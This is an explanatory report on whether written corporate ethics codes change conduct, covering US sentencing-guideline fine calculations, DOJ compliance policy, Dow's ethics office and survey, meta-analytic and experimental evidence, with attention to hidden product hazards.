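# Whether written corporate ethics codes change conduct when products carry hidden risks

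## What is a corporate code of ethics, and how do compliance offices write one?

A corporate code of ethics is a formal document that tells a company's managers and employees how to behave on issues such as gifts from suppliers, conflicts of interest and the reporting of misconduct. It goes by many names, including code of conduct, business principles and corporate credo. American companies adopted these codes partly because managers thought they were good for business, and partly because federal law allows lighter penalties for convicted companies that made a serious effort to prevent crime. A code should also guide decisions about hazards in the company's products, including hazards that only its staff can see.

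Kaptein and Schwartz's *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, a 2008 review of 79 studies with conflicting results, defines a business code as a "distinct and formal document containing a set of prescriptions". A company develops the code for itself, to guide at least its managers and employees in how they treat one another, the company, outsiders and society. "Formal" means that the board should approve the document, so unwritten office norms do not count. A code that an industry association writes for its members does not count either, because no single company developed it. A policy on a single issue, such as private use of the Internet, is a sub-code. Kaptein and Schwartz leave out the word "ethics" to avoid judging whether a company wrote its code for moral reasons or for its own advantage. They report that 52.5 percent of the world's 200 largest companies had a code in 2004.

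A compliance program consists of the code and the training, reporting channels, investigations, discipline and audits that support it. The ethics officer, who usually heads a compliance office, writes the code, trains staff in it and handles reports of breaches. A reporting channel is a hotline or office where employees can raise concerns, in some companies anonymously. Enforcement means investigating and punishing breaches, whoever commits them. Scholars use the term "decoupling" for cases where a company has a formal policy but makes daily decisions by other rules. This can happen even in a company with a code, a hotline and a full training schedule.

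A hidden product risk is a product hazard that people inside the company know of or suspect but that buyers and regulators cannot readily detect. For example, a test engineer at a company that makes hospital infusion pumps might find that one batch of batteries overheats after a year of use. A nurse switching on the pump would notice nothing, and the regulator would have only the test results that the company files. A sharp edge on the casing would not qualify, because any buyer can find it, and a defect that nobody at the company has noticed yet would not qualify either.

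People who claim that a code "works" may mean different things. A code might change an engineer's judgment, so that she comes to think it wrong to ship a faulty batch. It might change her stated intention, so that she answers in a survey that she would report the fault. Her behavior changes only if she does report it. Her managers may then stop the shipments, order more tests or ignore her report. Patients come to less harm only if the company removes the fault in time. Evidence that a code achieves one of these changes proves little about the next. Researchers can easily measure judgment and intention, often through self-reports, in which people describe their own conduct or their company's. To learn what a company did about a fault, they need its internal records. Kaptein and Schwartz note that the more ambitious the aim researchers set for a code, the less likely they are to find it effective,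 and reducing injuries to customers is a very ambitious aim.

### Why American companies adopted codes

Federal criminal law generally makes a company liable for crimes its agents commit. Judges sentencing a convicted company consult a chapter of the federal sentencing guidelines that first took effect on November 1, 1991, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025). The Commission, which writes the guidelines, designed the chapter to encourage companies to prevent, detect and report crimes themselves, and it offered lower fines to companies with an effective program for doing so.

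Congress added to the pressure with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting fraud at Enron. Section 406 requires a public company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers and, if not, to explain why. Section 301 requires the board's audit committee to set up a way for employees to complain, confidentially and anonymously, about accounting and auditing. Both sections deal with the company's accounting, so neither would help the engineer with the overheating battery.

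The Act also directed the U.S. Sentencing Commission to review whether its guidelines were strong enough to deter corporate crime. In 2004, according to its history of the chapter, the Commission moved its criteria for an effective program from the commentary into a separate guideline. In its published reasons for the amendment, it listed "internal crime prevention and self-policing" first among the safeguards it hoped to see.

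In *Establishing an Effective Ethics Office*, Sepesy (2006), who was deputy director of Dow Chemical's ethics office, gives five reasons why the office took the form it did. Four are legal: the sentencing guidelines, Sarbanes-Oxley, a Justice Department memo on when to charge corporations, and the *Caremark* case, in which a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate internal reporting system. The fifth is that a formal program "is good business". Dow set up the office in 1998, four years before Sarbanes-Oxley, so that law could explain the office's later growth but not its creation.

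### What a compliance program is worth when a judge sets the fine

The judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain from the offense, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Gain includes money saved. In one of the Commission's examples, a fraud over defective product testing, the gain is what the company saved by not testing the product as required.

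Suppose the base fine is $10 million, the table amount for offense level 28 in the 2025 edition. The judge then calculates a culpability score, which starts at 5 points for every company. A company gains points if senior people took part in the offense, or if it has a record of similar misconduct, violated a court order or obstructed the investigation. It loses points for having an effective program and for reporting the offense, cooperating and accepting responsibility. Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier, and multiplying the base fine by each gives the bottom and top of the fine range.

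At a score of 5, the multipliers are 1.0 and 2.0, so the fine ranges from $10 million to $20 million. Credit for an effective program subtracts 3 points. At a score of 2, the multipliers are 0.4 and 0.8, so the range is $4 million to $8 million. The credit lowers the minimum fine by $6 million and the maximum by $12 million, 60 percent in each case. Other combinations of points give the following ranges on the same base fine.

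| Situation | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program, no points added | 5 | 1.00 to 2.00 | $10m to $20m |
| Effective program | 2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | $4m to $8m |
| No program; the company reports early, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $0.5m to $2m |
| 5,000 or more employees; a senior executive took part; no credits | 10 | 2.00 to 4.00 | $20m to $40m |
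| 5,000 or more employees; a senior executive took part; credit for the program and for early reporting | 2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | $4m to $8m |

Early reporting takes off 5 points, more than the program does. A company that starts at 5 and reports early drops to zero, where the multipliers stop falling. The program can then only be a reason for the judge to choose a lower figure within the same range.

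The dollar amounts in the table have since changed. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2026) set November 1, 2026, as the effective date of that year's amendments. Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* reported that they include the first inflation adjustment since late 2015. An inflation adjustment changes which offense level yields a base fine of $10 million but doesn't affect the later calculations.

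A company with a program can still lose the credit if, after becoming aware of an offense, it "unreasonably delayed reporting the offense" to the authorities. The Commission allows a reasonable period for an internal investigation, and it does not require a report from a company that reasonably concluded, based on what it then knew, that no offense had occurred. This leaves a good deal of room for delay when a product carries hidden risks. The infusion-pump maker may know for a year that its batteries overheat before anyone there concludes that selling the pumps was a crime, and the rule on delay applies only once the company is aware of the crime.

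The company also forfeits the credit, as a rule, if a director, an executive officer or the head of a major unit took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. Willful ignorance means failing to investigate when the known circumstances would have led a reasonable person to do so. If the person involved ranks lower but still has real discretion, a plant manager for instance, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective and the company may try to prove otherwise. There is a way to keep the credit in spite of such involvement, but the company has to meet four conditions at once:

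- the officer who runs the program reports directly to the board or one of its committees;
- the program detected the offense before outsiders did or were likely to;
- the company promptly told the authorities;
- nobody who runs the program took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it.

The formula does not apply to many product cases. The Commission's list of offenses covered by the formula omits the guideline for violations of food, drug, medical-device and consumer-product regulations. The formula covers such a case only if the conduct also amounts to a listed offense, typically fraud. Otherwise the judge sets the fine under the general sentencing statutes, which do not provide the fixed discount that is the clearest financial reward for having a program. A program still matters for probation, which a judge must order for a convicted company that has 50 or more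 employees and no effective program.

According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), judges sentenced 4,946 organizations from fiscal year 1992 through 2021. Only 11 received the reduction for having a compliance program, and 89.6 percent had no program at all. If that percentage covers the whole group, roughly 500 organizations had some kind of program, and about one in fifty of them received the reduction. The Commission suggests that lacking a program may contribute to ending up in court. That is plausible, but the figures cannot show whether it is true, because they cover only convicted organizations. Companies with good programs may commit fewer crimes, but they may also persuade prosecutors to drop the case, which would keep them out of the count even if their conduct were no better.

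### How prosecutors judge a program

Prosecutors decide whether to charge a company before a judge computes any fine. Under the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), they weigh the adequacy of the company's compliance program both at the time of the offense and at the time of the charging decision. A company can therefore improve its standing by strengthening its program after the offense. Prosecutors following the memo that Dow's ethics office worked from had to determine whether a program was real or merely a "paper program", another term for decoupling.

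The Department of Justice's September 2024 compliance guidance was still the current general version in the June 2026 copy of its *Corporate Enforcement* page. It added the risks of new technology, including artificial intelligence, to what prosecutors examine, according to an official's speech in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*. Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program* reports that prosecutors now check whether a company tests that its technology works as intended and in line with its code of conduct, and whether it encourages staff to speak up or uses "practices that chill reporting".

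In December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance on advanced AI, which it calls "super intelligence". Prosecutors are to use it when they assess the compliance program of a business that builds such systems or puts them to work (Compliance Week, *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance*, 2026).

National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) reports that since March 10, prosecutors across the Justice Department decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully and repairs the damage in good time, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as especially egregious conduct. A company that narrowly misses those terms may get 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the guideline range. On the $10 million low end worked out above, it would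 pay $2.5 million to $5 million, before any points for cooperation. Repairing the damage includes having an effective compliance program. A company can build one after it is caught, which weakens the case for paying for one beforehand.

The other policy is an October 1 memo to the department's new fraud division. Kelley Drye's *DOJ Identifies New Corporate Fraud Charging Factors* (2026) reports that prosecutors there must give "great weight" to whether managers knew of the misconduct and whether anyone concealed it from the government or auditors. Misconduct that lasted three years or more also counts against a company. A product hazard that executives knew about and hid for years would count against a company on all three factors, provided that prosecutors can establish fraud.

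### How a compliance office writes a code

In principle, a compliance office starts with a risk assessment. Under the guidelines, a company must periodically assess which crimes its people might commit, how serious those crimes would be, and how likely they are given its business and history. It must then design its program around the most serious and most likely ones. The Commission gives the examples of a firm whose salespeople can set prices, which should guard against price-fixing, and a firm whose salespeople can describe a product's material characteristics, which should guard against fraud. The second example is the closest the guideline comes to product safety, but it concerns what salespeople tell customers. This part of the guideline does not require the company to look for hazards in the product itself.

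Dow set up 14 Regional Ethics and Compliance Committees, one for each of its business regions at the time, because local members knew the local risks, languages and customs. Each committee had the region's top business leader and one senior person each from finance, human resources and legal, all appointed by Dow's chief executive. This design suits bribery, harassment and false accounts, because the members already have the relevant expertise. The committees had no seat for a chemist, an engineer or a product-safety specialist, though they could call on one.

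Lawyers usually draft the code. All three founding members of Dow's ethics office came from its Legal Department. They were an assistant general counsel, who became director, a paralegal and an office professional. Management gave them a mandate to build a first-class office, and they had a little information on how other companies did it. Codes written by lawyers can be hard to read. In 2005 a compliance specialist examined the codes of half the Fortune 50, the largest American companies by revenue, and found that every one was above a 12th-grade reading level, while the workforce averaged an 8th-grade level. In OCEG's *The Code of Conduct Conundrum*, the specialist attributes this to attorneys who pieced the codes together to have "a document to wave in a defense situation". The numbers deserve only modest trust because they come from one reviewer's check of about 25 codes more than twenty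 years ago, and the article gives no method. They do fit the incentives, since a company that writes its code with prosecutors in mind has little reason to test whether its workers can understand it.

Lawyers review the code after it is drafted, which is harder for a multinational. Sepesy mentions that several European Union countries had limited anonymous helplines, and that the French data-protection authority had issued its own guidelines on whistleblowing, so a reporting procedure that American law encouraged could create legal problems in France. Lawyers also have to compare the draft with industry practice and government standards, because a company that ignores either weakens its claim to have an effective program.

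Then the board approves the text. Dow first printed a code booklet in 1999, in more than a dozen languages. Its board approved a second, fuller code in July 2003, and Dow put the translations on its internal network and public website. After the vote, the guidelines still require directors to know what the program contains and how it operates, and to oversee its effectiveness. The officer who runs it day to day must have adequate resources, suitable authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees.

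Training brings a code to the employees it is meant for. Dow gave many employees Internet access in the 1990s, and in 1999 it found that a group of them had been searching for pornography and sharing it. The ethics office, which had mostly answered questions and taken complaints, joined the legal and human resources departments in investigating and disciplining them. It then sent an online course on respect and responsibility to more than 41,000 employees in many countries, its first attempt to train everyone. The vendor's software let the office assign courses to particular jobs and track who had completed them, though completion shows only that an employee reached the last screen. Sepesy also worried that too many courses would overwhelm the staff.

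Many companies then have employees certify in writing that they have read the code and will follow it. Dow's ethics office delivered certifications along with its courses. The guidelines do not list certification among the minimum elements of a program, but a signature helps a company show later that an offender knew the rule.

The guidelines also require a company to have and publicize a system through which employees and agents can report possible crimes, or seek advice about them, without fear of retaliation. An outside vendor ran Dow's EthicsLine, a telephone line that callers could use anonymously. People could also write to, telephone or visit the office, which the company put in a quiet part of its headquarters so that visitors would attract less notice. Some slipped letters under the door. Sepesy writes that most people hesitate to contact such an office because they fear that nothing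 will happen or that someone will retaliate.

Dow followed a single written procedure for evaluating each report, investigating it, recording it in a central database and later checking that managers had made the corrections they agreed to. When a case was complex or an internal inquiry might look biased, the ethics office brought in company experts in the subject of the complaint, and sometimes outsiders. For a complaint about a product, those experts might well be colleagues of the people who had approved it. Hiring outsiders could address this conflict of interest, but the office and the regional committee decided case by case whether to do so.

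The last step is revising the program. The guidelines require a company to evaluate its program periodically and to change it where necessary after a crime. Dow used its database for this, tracking trends in complaints and identifying gaps in training. Because this method relies on reported concerns, it misses any kind of misconduct that nobody reports. Sepesy describes all of these procedures as an insider and gives no figures on whether misconduct at Dow fell.

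### What codes cover, and where product safety fits

The rules that prompted companies to write codes also shaped what the codes cover. The New York Stock Exchange requires a listed company to adopt a code for its directors, officers and employees. The exchange's commentary recommends seven topics: conflicts of interest, corporate opportunities, confidentiality, fair dealing, the protection of company assets, compliance with laws, and the reporting of illegal or unethical behavior. Product safety is not a separate topic. It falls under compliance with laws, so a code based on this list may not cover a hazard that breaks no specific rule.

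Dow's online courses for 2006 show a similar pattern in what an ethics office worked on. They covered nine subjects: conflicts of interest, questionable payments, records management, document creation, financial reporting, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (the American law against bribing foreign officials), preventing sexual harassment, respect and responsibility, and travel and expense reporting. Two of the nine dealt with improper payments, but none dealt with the safety of the chemicals Dow sold. This doesn't mean Dow ignored safety, since other departments ran substantial classroom training and an Environmental Health and Safety function helped the ethics office with its cases. But this arrangement separates responsibility for the code from knowledge of the product.

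A code's level of detail matters as well as its topics. Kaptein and Schwartz describe codes as ranging from general statements of mission and values to specific procedures and rules. A rule on gifts is easy to make specific, with a dollar limit and a form to fill in. A company could make a product safety rule equally specific. The rule could require any engineer who sees a test result outside the design limits to send it to a named safety board within two days, and forbid shipment until the board replies. The company could instead write only that customers' safety comes first. Both an employee and an investigator can tell whether the employee has broken the two-day rule. But an engineer and a sales director who disagree about whether to ship may each sincerely believe they are following the general statement.

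Dow's reporting channel took concerns about possible violations of law or company policy. Sepesy's examples are questions about conflicts of interest, reports of disrespectful behavior, and allegations of fraud or misuse of company funds. An engineer worried about a test result for a batch of product could have used the same telephone line, but only if she saw the result as a possible violation.

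## Do companies with codes behave better than companies without them?

In surveys, people who work under a code report slightly better conduct, both their own and their company's, than people who work without one. Researchers who used official records of violations mostly found no difference, but with such small samples they could have missed a slight one. Neither kind of research provides much evidence about dangerous products, because few researchers asked about them.

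### Counting the studies

Researchers found codes effective in 35 percent of the 79 studies that Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed, weakly effective in 16 percent and without significant effect in 33 percent. Another 14 percent gave mixed results. The one negative result came from the Ethics Resource Center, an American research organization, in 1994. Employees thought worse of conduct at their workplace if it had only a code, and better of it if it also had ethics training and an ethics office.

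About half the studies therefore favor codes to some degree, but counting studies is a crude measure because it gives a survey of 101 employees at two hotels as much weight as an eight-year study of 485 manufacturers. The review also classifies studies loosely. Its table lists the manufacturer study, Mathews (1987), under three headings, which are weak effect, no effect and mixed results. The table also places a survey of corporate controllers and accountants among the positive results, although according to the review's text, respondents saw no improvement in behavior after their companies adopted codes.

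How researchers gathered their data matters more than these slips. In 61 percent of the studies, they asked people what they thought happened in practice. Only four studies used more or less objective data, such as civil actions against the company. Questionnaires generally produced more favorable results than other methods, especially when people judged their own company's code. In 1981, for example, Bowman asked one person at each of 650 companies whether the company's code helped ensure sound conduct. The answers were positive, but a person speaking for a company has little reason to call its code useless.

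### Averaging the results

A meta-analysis improves on a simple count of studies by converting each study's result to a common scale and averaging the results, with more weight for larger samples. Schell-Busey (2009) conducted what she describes as the first meta-analysis on ethics codes in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a doctoral dissertation in criminology. Her search of ten databases returned 86,199 hits and led to 173 studies of codes. Many of these only described what codes contain or how common they are, and she ended with 36 studies. In 31 of them, researchers compared people or companies with and without a code, while the other five concerned only top management's support. All 36 date from before 2004.

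The common scale is the standardized effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores. Suppose employees rate their own honesty from 1 to 7. Those with a code average 5.2, those without average 5.0, and scores typically vary by one point around each average. Then d is 0.2 divided by 1, or 0.2. Schell-Busey weighted each d by its precision. This alone would make a study with 200 people in each group count about four times as much as one with 50 in each, but she also allowed the true effect to differ from study to study, which makes the weights more even. For 29 of the 36 studies, she had to work out the effect from other statistics, such as correlations or significance tests, because the researchers hadn't published the averages and spreads she needed.

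She kept people's answers about their own conduct separate from their answers about their company's conduct, because a pattern among individuals might not hold among companies.

| Comparison | Effect sizes pooled | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own behavior, with and without a code | 8 | d = 0.20 | Someone from the code group outscores someone from the other group about 56% of the time |
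| Company behavior, with and without a code | 10 | d = 0.17 | The same comparison favors the code group about 55% of the time |
| Company behavior, by how far the company enforces its code | 2 | correlation = 0.14 | Enforcement accounts for about 2% of the variation in behavior |

Chance alone would give 50 percent in the first two rows. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small.

An effect this small also explains some of the disagreement that Kaptein and Schwartz found. If the true difference is 0.20, a researcher with 50 people in each group has about a one in six chance of getting a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to four in five would take nearly 400 people in each group. Many researchers could therefore study codes competently and still report that they have no effect.

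The averages could also be too high. Schell-Busey wrote to experts and searched research institutes for unpublished work, but found nothing that met her criteria. If researchers who found no effect were less likely to publish, the studies she found would exaggerate the benefit of codes.

A larger problem is that most of the outcome data were self-reports, and only about 5 percent came from official records. All ten effect sizes for company behavior came from asking individuals what their company did. Schell-Busey dropped a study that had gathered violation data company by company because she could not properly combine it with the others. Her figure of 0.17 therefore means that people at companies with codes describe their employers a little more favorably, but it does not establish whether those employers break fewer rules.

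### Enforcement and top management

A correlation of 0.14 is roughly a d of 0.28, so enforcing a code seems to matter somewhat more than having one. But that correlation comes from only two effect sizes. Eleven studies had tested enforcement in some form, and Schell-Busey had to drop five because they lacked data or measured something she could not compare. In the two that produced the correlation, researchers measured enforcement by how strongly people agreed that their company enforced its code.

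Studies found an effect of enforcement more often for companies than for individuals. Three of the four studies that tested whether enforcement affected the judgments, intentions or behavior of companies found a significant effect. Of the seven studies of individuals, three found an effect, three found none and one had mixed results. *Good apples in good barrels*, a paper on conscientious employees, notes that meta-analyses suggest strong enforcement reduces unethical behavior, but that they rest on a limited number of studies.

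The results for top management are more consistent. Schell-Busey found that top management's support, codes and enforcement each had a positive, significant effect on ethical decisions and behavior. Several studies found an effect from management but none from codes. D'Aquila, for instance, surveyed 188 accountants and found that the tone set by management affected whether they intended to submit fraudulent financial statements, but a code did not. Chonko and Hunt reported the same pattern for the behavior of marketing researchers' companies.

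Most of these researchers asked employees how strongly they agreed that, for example, top management does not tolerate unethical behavior. Often the same employees then rated the company's conduct. Liking the boss or resenting a missed promotion may raise or lower both ratings together, which would produce a correlation even if the boss's attitude had no effect on conduct. Surveys that get both ratings from the same employees should therefore carry less weight than studies that get them from different sources.

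In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño pooled more than 30 years of research on three sources of unethical choices at work: the person, the moral issue at hand and the organization. They concluded that such choices have many causes and called for research that examines the different sets of causes together. A researcher who compares companies only by whether they have a code may therefore credit the code with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it, such as strict supervisors or a more honest staff.

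They also found, unexpectedly, that several of the factors predicted behavior better than intention. They suggested that people may act on an "ethical impulse" as well as by calculation. If so, a written rule may do little at the moment of choice, because an employee acting on impulse doesn't stop to look it up.

In *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, Kaptein (2009) proposed that five factors besides a code's existence determine its impact, including its content. Most researchers in the pooled studies recorded only whether a company had a code, so an unread booklet would count the same as a code that managers used every week.

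### What the official records show

Mathews compared the codes of American manufacturers with civil actions that four federal agencies brought between 1973 and 1980. She tried to account for how many of 64 issues each code addressed and for the time a code might take to work. According to Kaptein and Schwartz, she found a slight but statistically insignificant effect on illegal behavior. Schell-Busey reports that Mathews ran various statistical models and found that a code made no difference to whether a company committed violations or how many.

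McKendall and colleagues (2002) studied violations of federal workplace-safety rules at 108 manufacturing firms. A code of ethics was unrelated to serious, willful, repeat or other violations, each examined separately. These violations are close to product-safety failures because they involve physical hazards to people. But a worker can often see an unguarded machine, and an inspector can visit the plant, while a customer cannot inspect a battery's test history.

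Schnatterly (2003) matched 57 firms that had committed economic crimes, according to articles in the *Wall Street Journal*, with 57 that had no record of crime over a ten-year period. Having a code was unrelated to whether a firm committed a crime, but firms with codes committed fewer crimes. A code might limit misconduct at a firm where some has already occurred, perhaps by leading an employee to report it sooner. Another possible explanation is that the firms with codes had better lawyers and some of their offenses never reached the newspaper.

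The two null results from official records rule out a large effect more convincingly than a small one, so they do not prove that codes do nothing. A rough calculation suggests that if half the companies in each sample had codes and the true difference was 0.17, as in the surveys, Mathews would have missed it about half the time, even with 485 companies. With 108, McKendall and colleagues would have missed it more than four times in five.

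Official records also count only the violations that an agency found and acted on, so they depend on the agency's attention as well as the company's conduct. Kaptein and Schwartz point out that regulators may find a company with a code an easier target, perhaps because the company has put its own standards in writing. The problem is worse for hidden product risks, because a company that concealed a defect throughout the period would have a clean record on that defect.

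### Why the surveys look better

Adams and colleagues (2001) surveyed 766 working Americans, 465 of them at companies with codes, and found that those with codes rated ethical behavior more highly, including their own. They may have behaved better, or they may have learned to describe the same behavior in more acceptable terms. People tend to describe themselves and their employers favorably, and a code may strengthen that tendency by teaching them which answers are expected. For example, an employee who has just completed the annual ethics course knows how she should answer a question about padding expenses.

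Surveys can also err in the other direction. An employee who learns from a code that a supplier's gift is a conflict of interest will report as a violation what she would once have considered ordinary courtesy. A code that worked would then make the company look worse, at least for the first year or two.

Among the 613 American management accountants in Somers's *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context* (2001), those at companies with codes perceived less wrongdoing but were no more inclined to report the unethical behavior they did observe. The first result could mean that there was less misconduct or that people hid it better. The second is worrying for product safety, because senior managers learn of a hidden hazard only if someone who sees it reports it. Professional codes, which accountants share across employers, made no difference to either result.

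Later research did little to move beyond perceptions. *An Updated Inquiry into the Study of Corporate Codes of Ethics* (Babri, Davidson and Helin, 2019) reviewed 100 empirical papers published from mid-2005 to mid-2016. Nearly half examined what codes contain, and the review found the contents still mostly self-defensive. People generally viewed codes positively, but the codes' consequences could be good or bad. The previous review, by Helin and Sandström, covered 1994 to mid-2005 and found that code-related behavior seemed to be "a question of perception, not action".

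Some favorable surveys are also weaker evidence than they seem. Murphy and colleagues (1992) asked about 18 kinds of behavior in service companies and found that codes went with better conduct on 13 of them, but only two of those 13 results were statistically significant. Testing 18 behaviors at the usual 5 percent level should produce about one significant result by chance.

### Which companies have codes

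Some companies choose to adopt codes and others are forced to, and the reasons can affect the comparison as much as the codes do. Suppose codes have no effect, and that 100 companies are well run and 100 are badly run. Over a decade, 10 percent of the well-run companies break the law, as do 30 percent of the badly run ones. If 80 of the well-run companies and 40 of the badly run ones have codes, then 20 of the 120 companies with codes break the law, or 17 percent. Of the 80 companies without codes, 20 break the law, or 25 percent. A researcher who did not know which companies were well run would conclude that codes reduce crime by a third.

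Suppose the adoption rates were reversed, so that 80 of the badly run companies had codes because prosecutors or angry shareholders demanded them, and only 40 of the well-run companies did. Then 23 percent of companies with codes would offend, compared with 15 percent of those without, and codes would appear to cause crime even though they had no effect.

This second pattern may appear in Singleton and colleagues' (2003) study of 492 cooperatives, such as credit unions and rural electric utilities. Fraud was more common among cooperatives with a formal ethics policy, and also among those with ethics training and monitoring. Schell-Busey suggests that these organizations may have used their codes for show, but they may also have adopted the policies after a fraud, or discovered more fraud because they were monitoring for it. Kaptein and Schwartz raise a similar doubt about Mathews's study,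 since companies facing legal action have an additional reason to write a code.

One remedy is to follow the same company before and after it adopts a code. Kaptein and Wempe did this at Schiphol, the Amsterdam airport, using an internal record of damage as well as a questionnaire. Six months after the code came in, damage to company vehicles had fallen by 25 percent. Research on codes rarely includes real outcomes like this. But there was no comparison airport, and six months is a short time. Kaptein and Schwartz warn that early measurements can look too good, because companies find it difficult to keep up their initial enthusiasm. They would prefer to follow several companies for years, with repeated measurements before and after the code.

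Comparing companies with and without codes has become harder among large companies. Babri and colleagues cite a 2013 count in which 95 percent of the Fortune 100 had a code, and the few without one are unlikely to be typical in other ways. Assigning codes at random can address this problem, and researchers have done so in experiments with individuals facing hypothetical or simulated decisions.

### How little the research says about dangerous products

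Most researchers asked about conduct that is common and easy to describe. Weaver and Ferrell asked 133 marketing managers about 17 behaviors, and those whose companies had codes reported significantly less of five: padding expense accounts, giving gifts for preferential treatment, doing personal business at work, calling in sick to take a day off, and stealing supplies. A code could reduce all five without changing how a company handles a hidden product risk, such as a battery that overheats.

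The meta-analysis cannot isolate product hazards either. Schell-Busey followed a list by the criminologist Ronald Akers and divided misconduct into acts against the company, acts against society and mixtures of the two. The list puts the fraudulent sale of unsafe products in the same category as price fixing, false advertising and tax fraud, so a result for the whole category could come entirely from the other offenses.

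Stohs and Brannick (1999) asked 348 Irish managers to judge various acts. Codes affected their judgments of unfair pricing and delayed payments, but not of tax evasion, pollution or selling unsafe products. Perhaps almost everyone already thought it wrong to sell an unsafe product, so a code could change few opinions. A manager's industry predicted these judgments better than a code did.

Ghiselli and Ismail (1999) found more mixed results. Codes were associated with stricter judgments of a group of company-policy violations that included customer safety, and of matters such as misrepresenting facts to customers. They made no significant difference to judgments about food safety and sanitation. The customer-safety result is mildly encouraging, but that group also included offenses such as substance use, so it is hard to say how much of the effect concerned safety.

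Boo and Koh (2001) asked about bribery, exceeding pollution limits, and ignoring unfavorable reports on a product, which is the behavior closest to a hidden product risk. People at companies with codes thought their organizations were more likely to act ethically, and more likely still if the code was enforced. They were predicting how their employers would behave, and they might never see an unfavorable product report themselves.

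## Do experiments show that a code changes what people decide?

Experiments show that a code sometimes changes people's decisions, usually only slightly. In some experiments, people who had just read a code, or a letter from the company president, made more honest choices than people who had not, while in others researchers detected no difference. Most of the tasks involved gifts, kickbacks, expense claims or false accounts, and participants usually only said what they would do.

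### What random assignment adds

Companies that adopt codes may differ from other companies in ways that also affect conduct. An experimenter avoids this problem by deciding at random who reads the code. Suppose she recruits 200 managers, 80 of them unusually scrupulous, and tosses a coin to assign each one to a group. About 40 of the scrupulous managers will land in each group. The groups will also be roughly balanced on any other trait, such as having a strict boss or being in debt, even if she never asked about it. If the group with the code then behaves better by more than chance would explain, either the code or something she handed out with it caused the difference.

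People also learn from a code which survey answers sound right, and random assignment does not solve this problem. Experimenters can reduce it by watching what people do when real money is at stake, but few who study company codes have done so. Experiments of any kind were scarce for a long time. Kaptein and Schwartz counted only five laboratory experiments among the 79 studies they reviewed.

### Kickbacks, in-baskets and false accounts

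Hegarty and Sims ran one of the five experiments in 1979. As Kaptein and Schwartz describe it, 165 business students made a series of marketing decisions in a simulated company, including whether to pay kickbacks. One group had a letter from the company president supporting ethical behavior, while another had a letter from him that did not mention ethics. The first group made ethical choices more often, and Hegarty and Sims concluded that a company's ethics policy significantly reduces unethical decisions.

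Both groups heard from the president, so the difference came from the content of the letter rather than the attention. But the letter also showed what the president wanted. The experiment therefore combines a written policy with the support of top management, which the surveys also had trouble separating.

Laczniak and Inderrieden (1987), in *The Influence of Stated Organizational Concern upon Ethical Decision Making*, gave 113 MBA students with some managerial experience an in-basket exercise, in which each participant plays a manager and decides what to do about each item in a pile of letters and memos. Some items suggested breaking the law, and others suggested conduct that was unethical but legal. The researchers also varied how much the company seemed to care about ethics. A control group saw no sign of concern, while the group with the strongest treatment received a code of ethics,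 a letter from the chief executive endorsing it, and specific penalties for misconduct.

Only the combination of the code, the letter and the penalties changed students' decisions, and only when the suggested act was illegal, so the change can't be attributed to the code alone. With 113 people spread over several groups, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

Even the strongest treatment had no detectable effect on legal but unethical choices, and this result matters more for product safety. If a maker of infusion pumps learns that its batteries overheat and no regulation limits battery temperature, shipping the pumps might be wrong without clearly being a crime.

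Brief, Dukerich and colleagues (1996), in *What's wrong with the treadway commission report?*, gave executives and controllers (the managers in charge of a company's accounts) hypothetical situations that invited fraudulent financial reporting. The title refers to an American commission that had recommended written codes as a protection against such fraud. Across three studies, many participants misrepresented the accounts, and neither codes of conduct, personal values, nor the two combined played a significant part in their decisions. This result is more discouraging than a similar one from students, who may not decide as executives do, because the participants were experienced, the problem was familiar, and codes address fraudulent reporting directly.

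### A thousand managers at one company

A much larger experiment took place inside a multinational European company in early 2015. The company emailed 4,659 randomly selected managers, and 1,005 completed the study online. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of 11 groups. Ten groups received a one-page code from a fictitious company called TenCon, followed by a short training on it, and the eleventh received neither. All ten codes contained the same rules but differed in presentation. For example, one had pictures of correct behavior, and another had a foreword about the company's values.

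The managers then read four situations and rated from 1 to 6 how likely they were to do the wrong thing, which was to take or sell a business partner's VIP ticket to a Formula One race, charge the company for a double room shared with a spouse, warn a friend about bad earnings before the company published them, or claim a private dinner as a business expense. The ratings added up to a score between 4 and 24, with higher scores meaning less ethical intentions.

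Managers without a code averaged 7.6, and those with any of the ten codes averaged 6.6. The one-point gap is about a quarter of a point per situation. The effect size (d) is roughly 0.3, somewhat larger than in the pooled survey results but still small. The code accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in the managers' answers.

The managers in the group without a TenCon code worked for a company that had its own code and compulsory compliance training, and the researchers had based the TenCon rules on that code. The experiment therefore measured the effect of rereading familiar rules a few minutes before a decision, rather than the effect of giving a code to a company that has none. Few engineers will have read the code that recently when they get a worrying test result.

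The researchers argued that a code's design matters more than its existence, since some versions did better than no code and others did not. After they controlled for the managers' backgrounds, the most robust results came from three versions: one with pictures of correct behavior, one with a foreword about values, and one with strict wording that left little room for interpretation. Examples of good or bad behavior did not help significantly.

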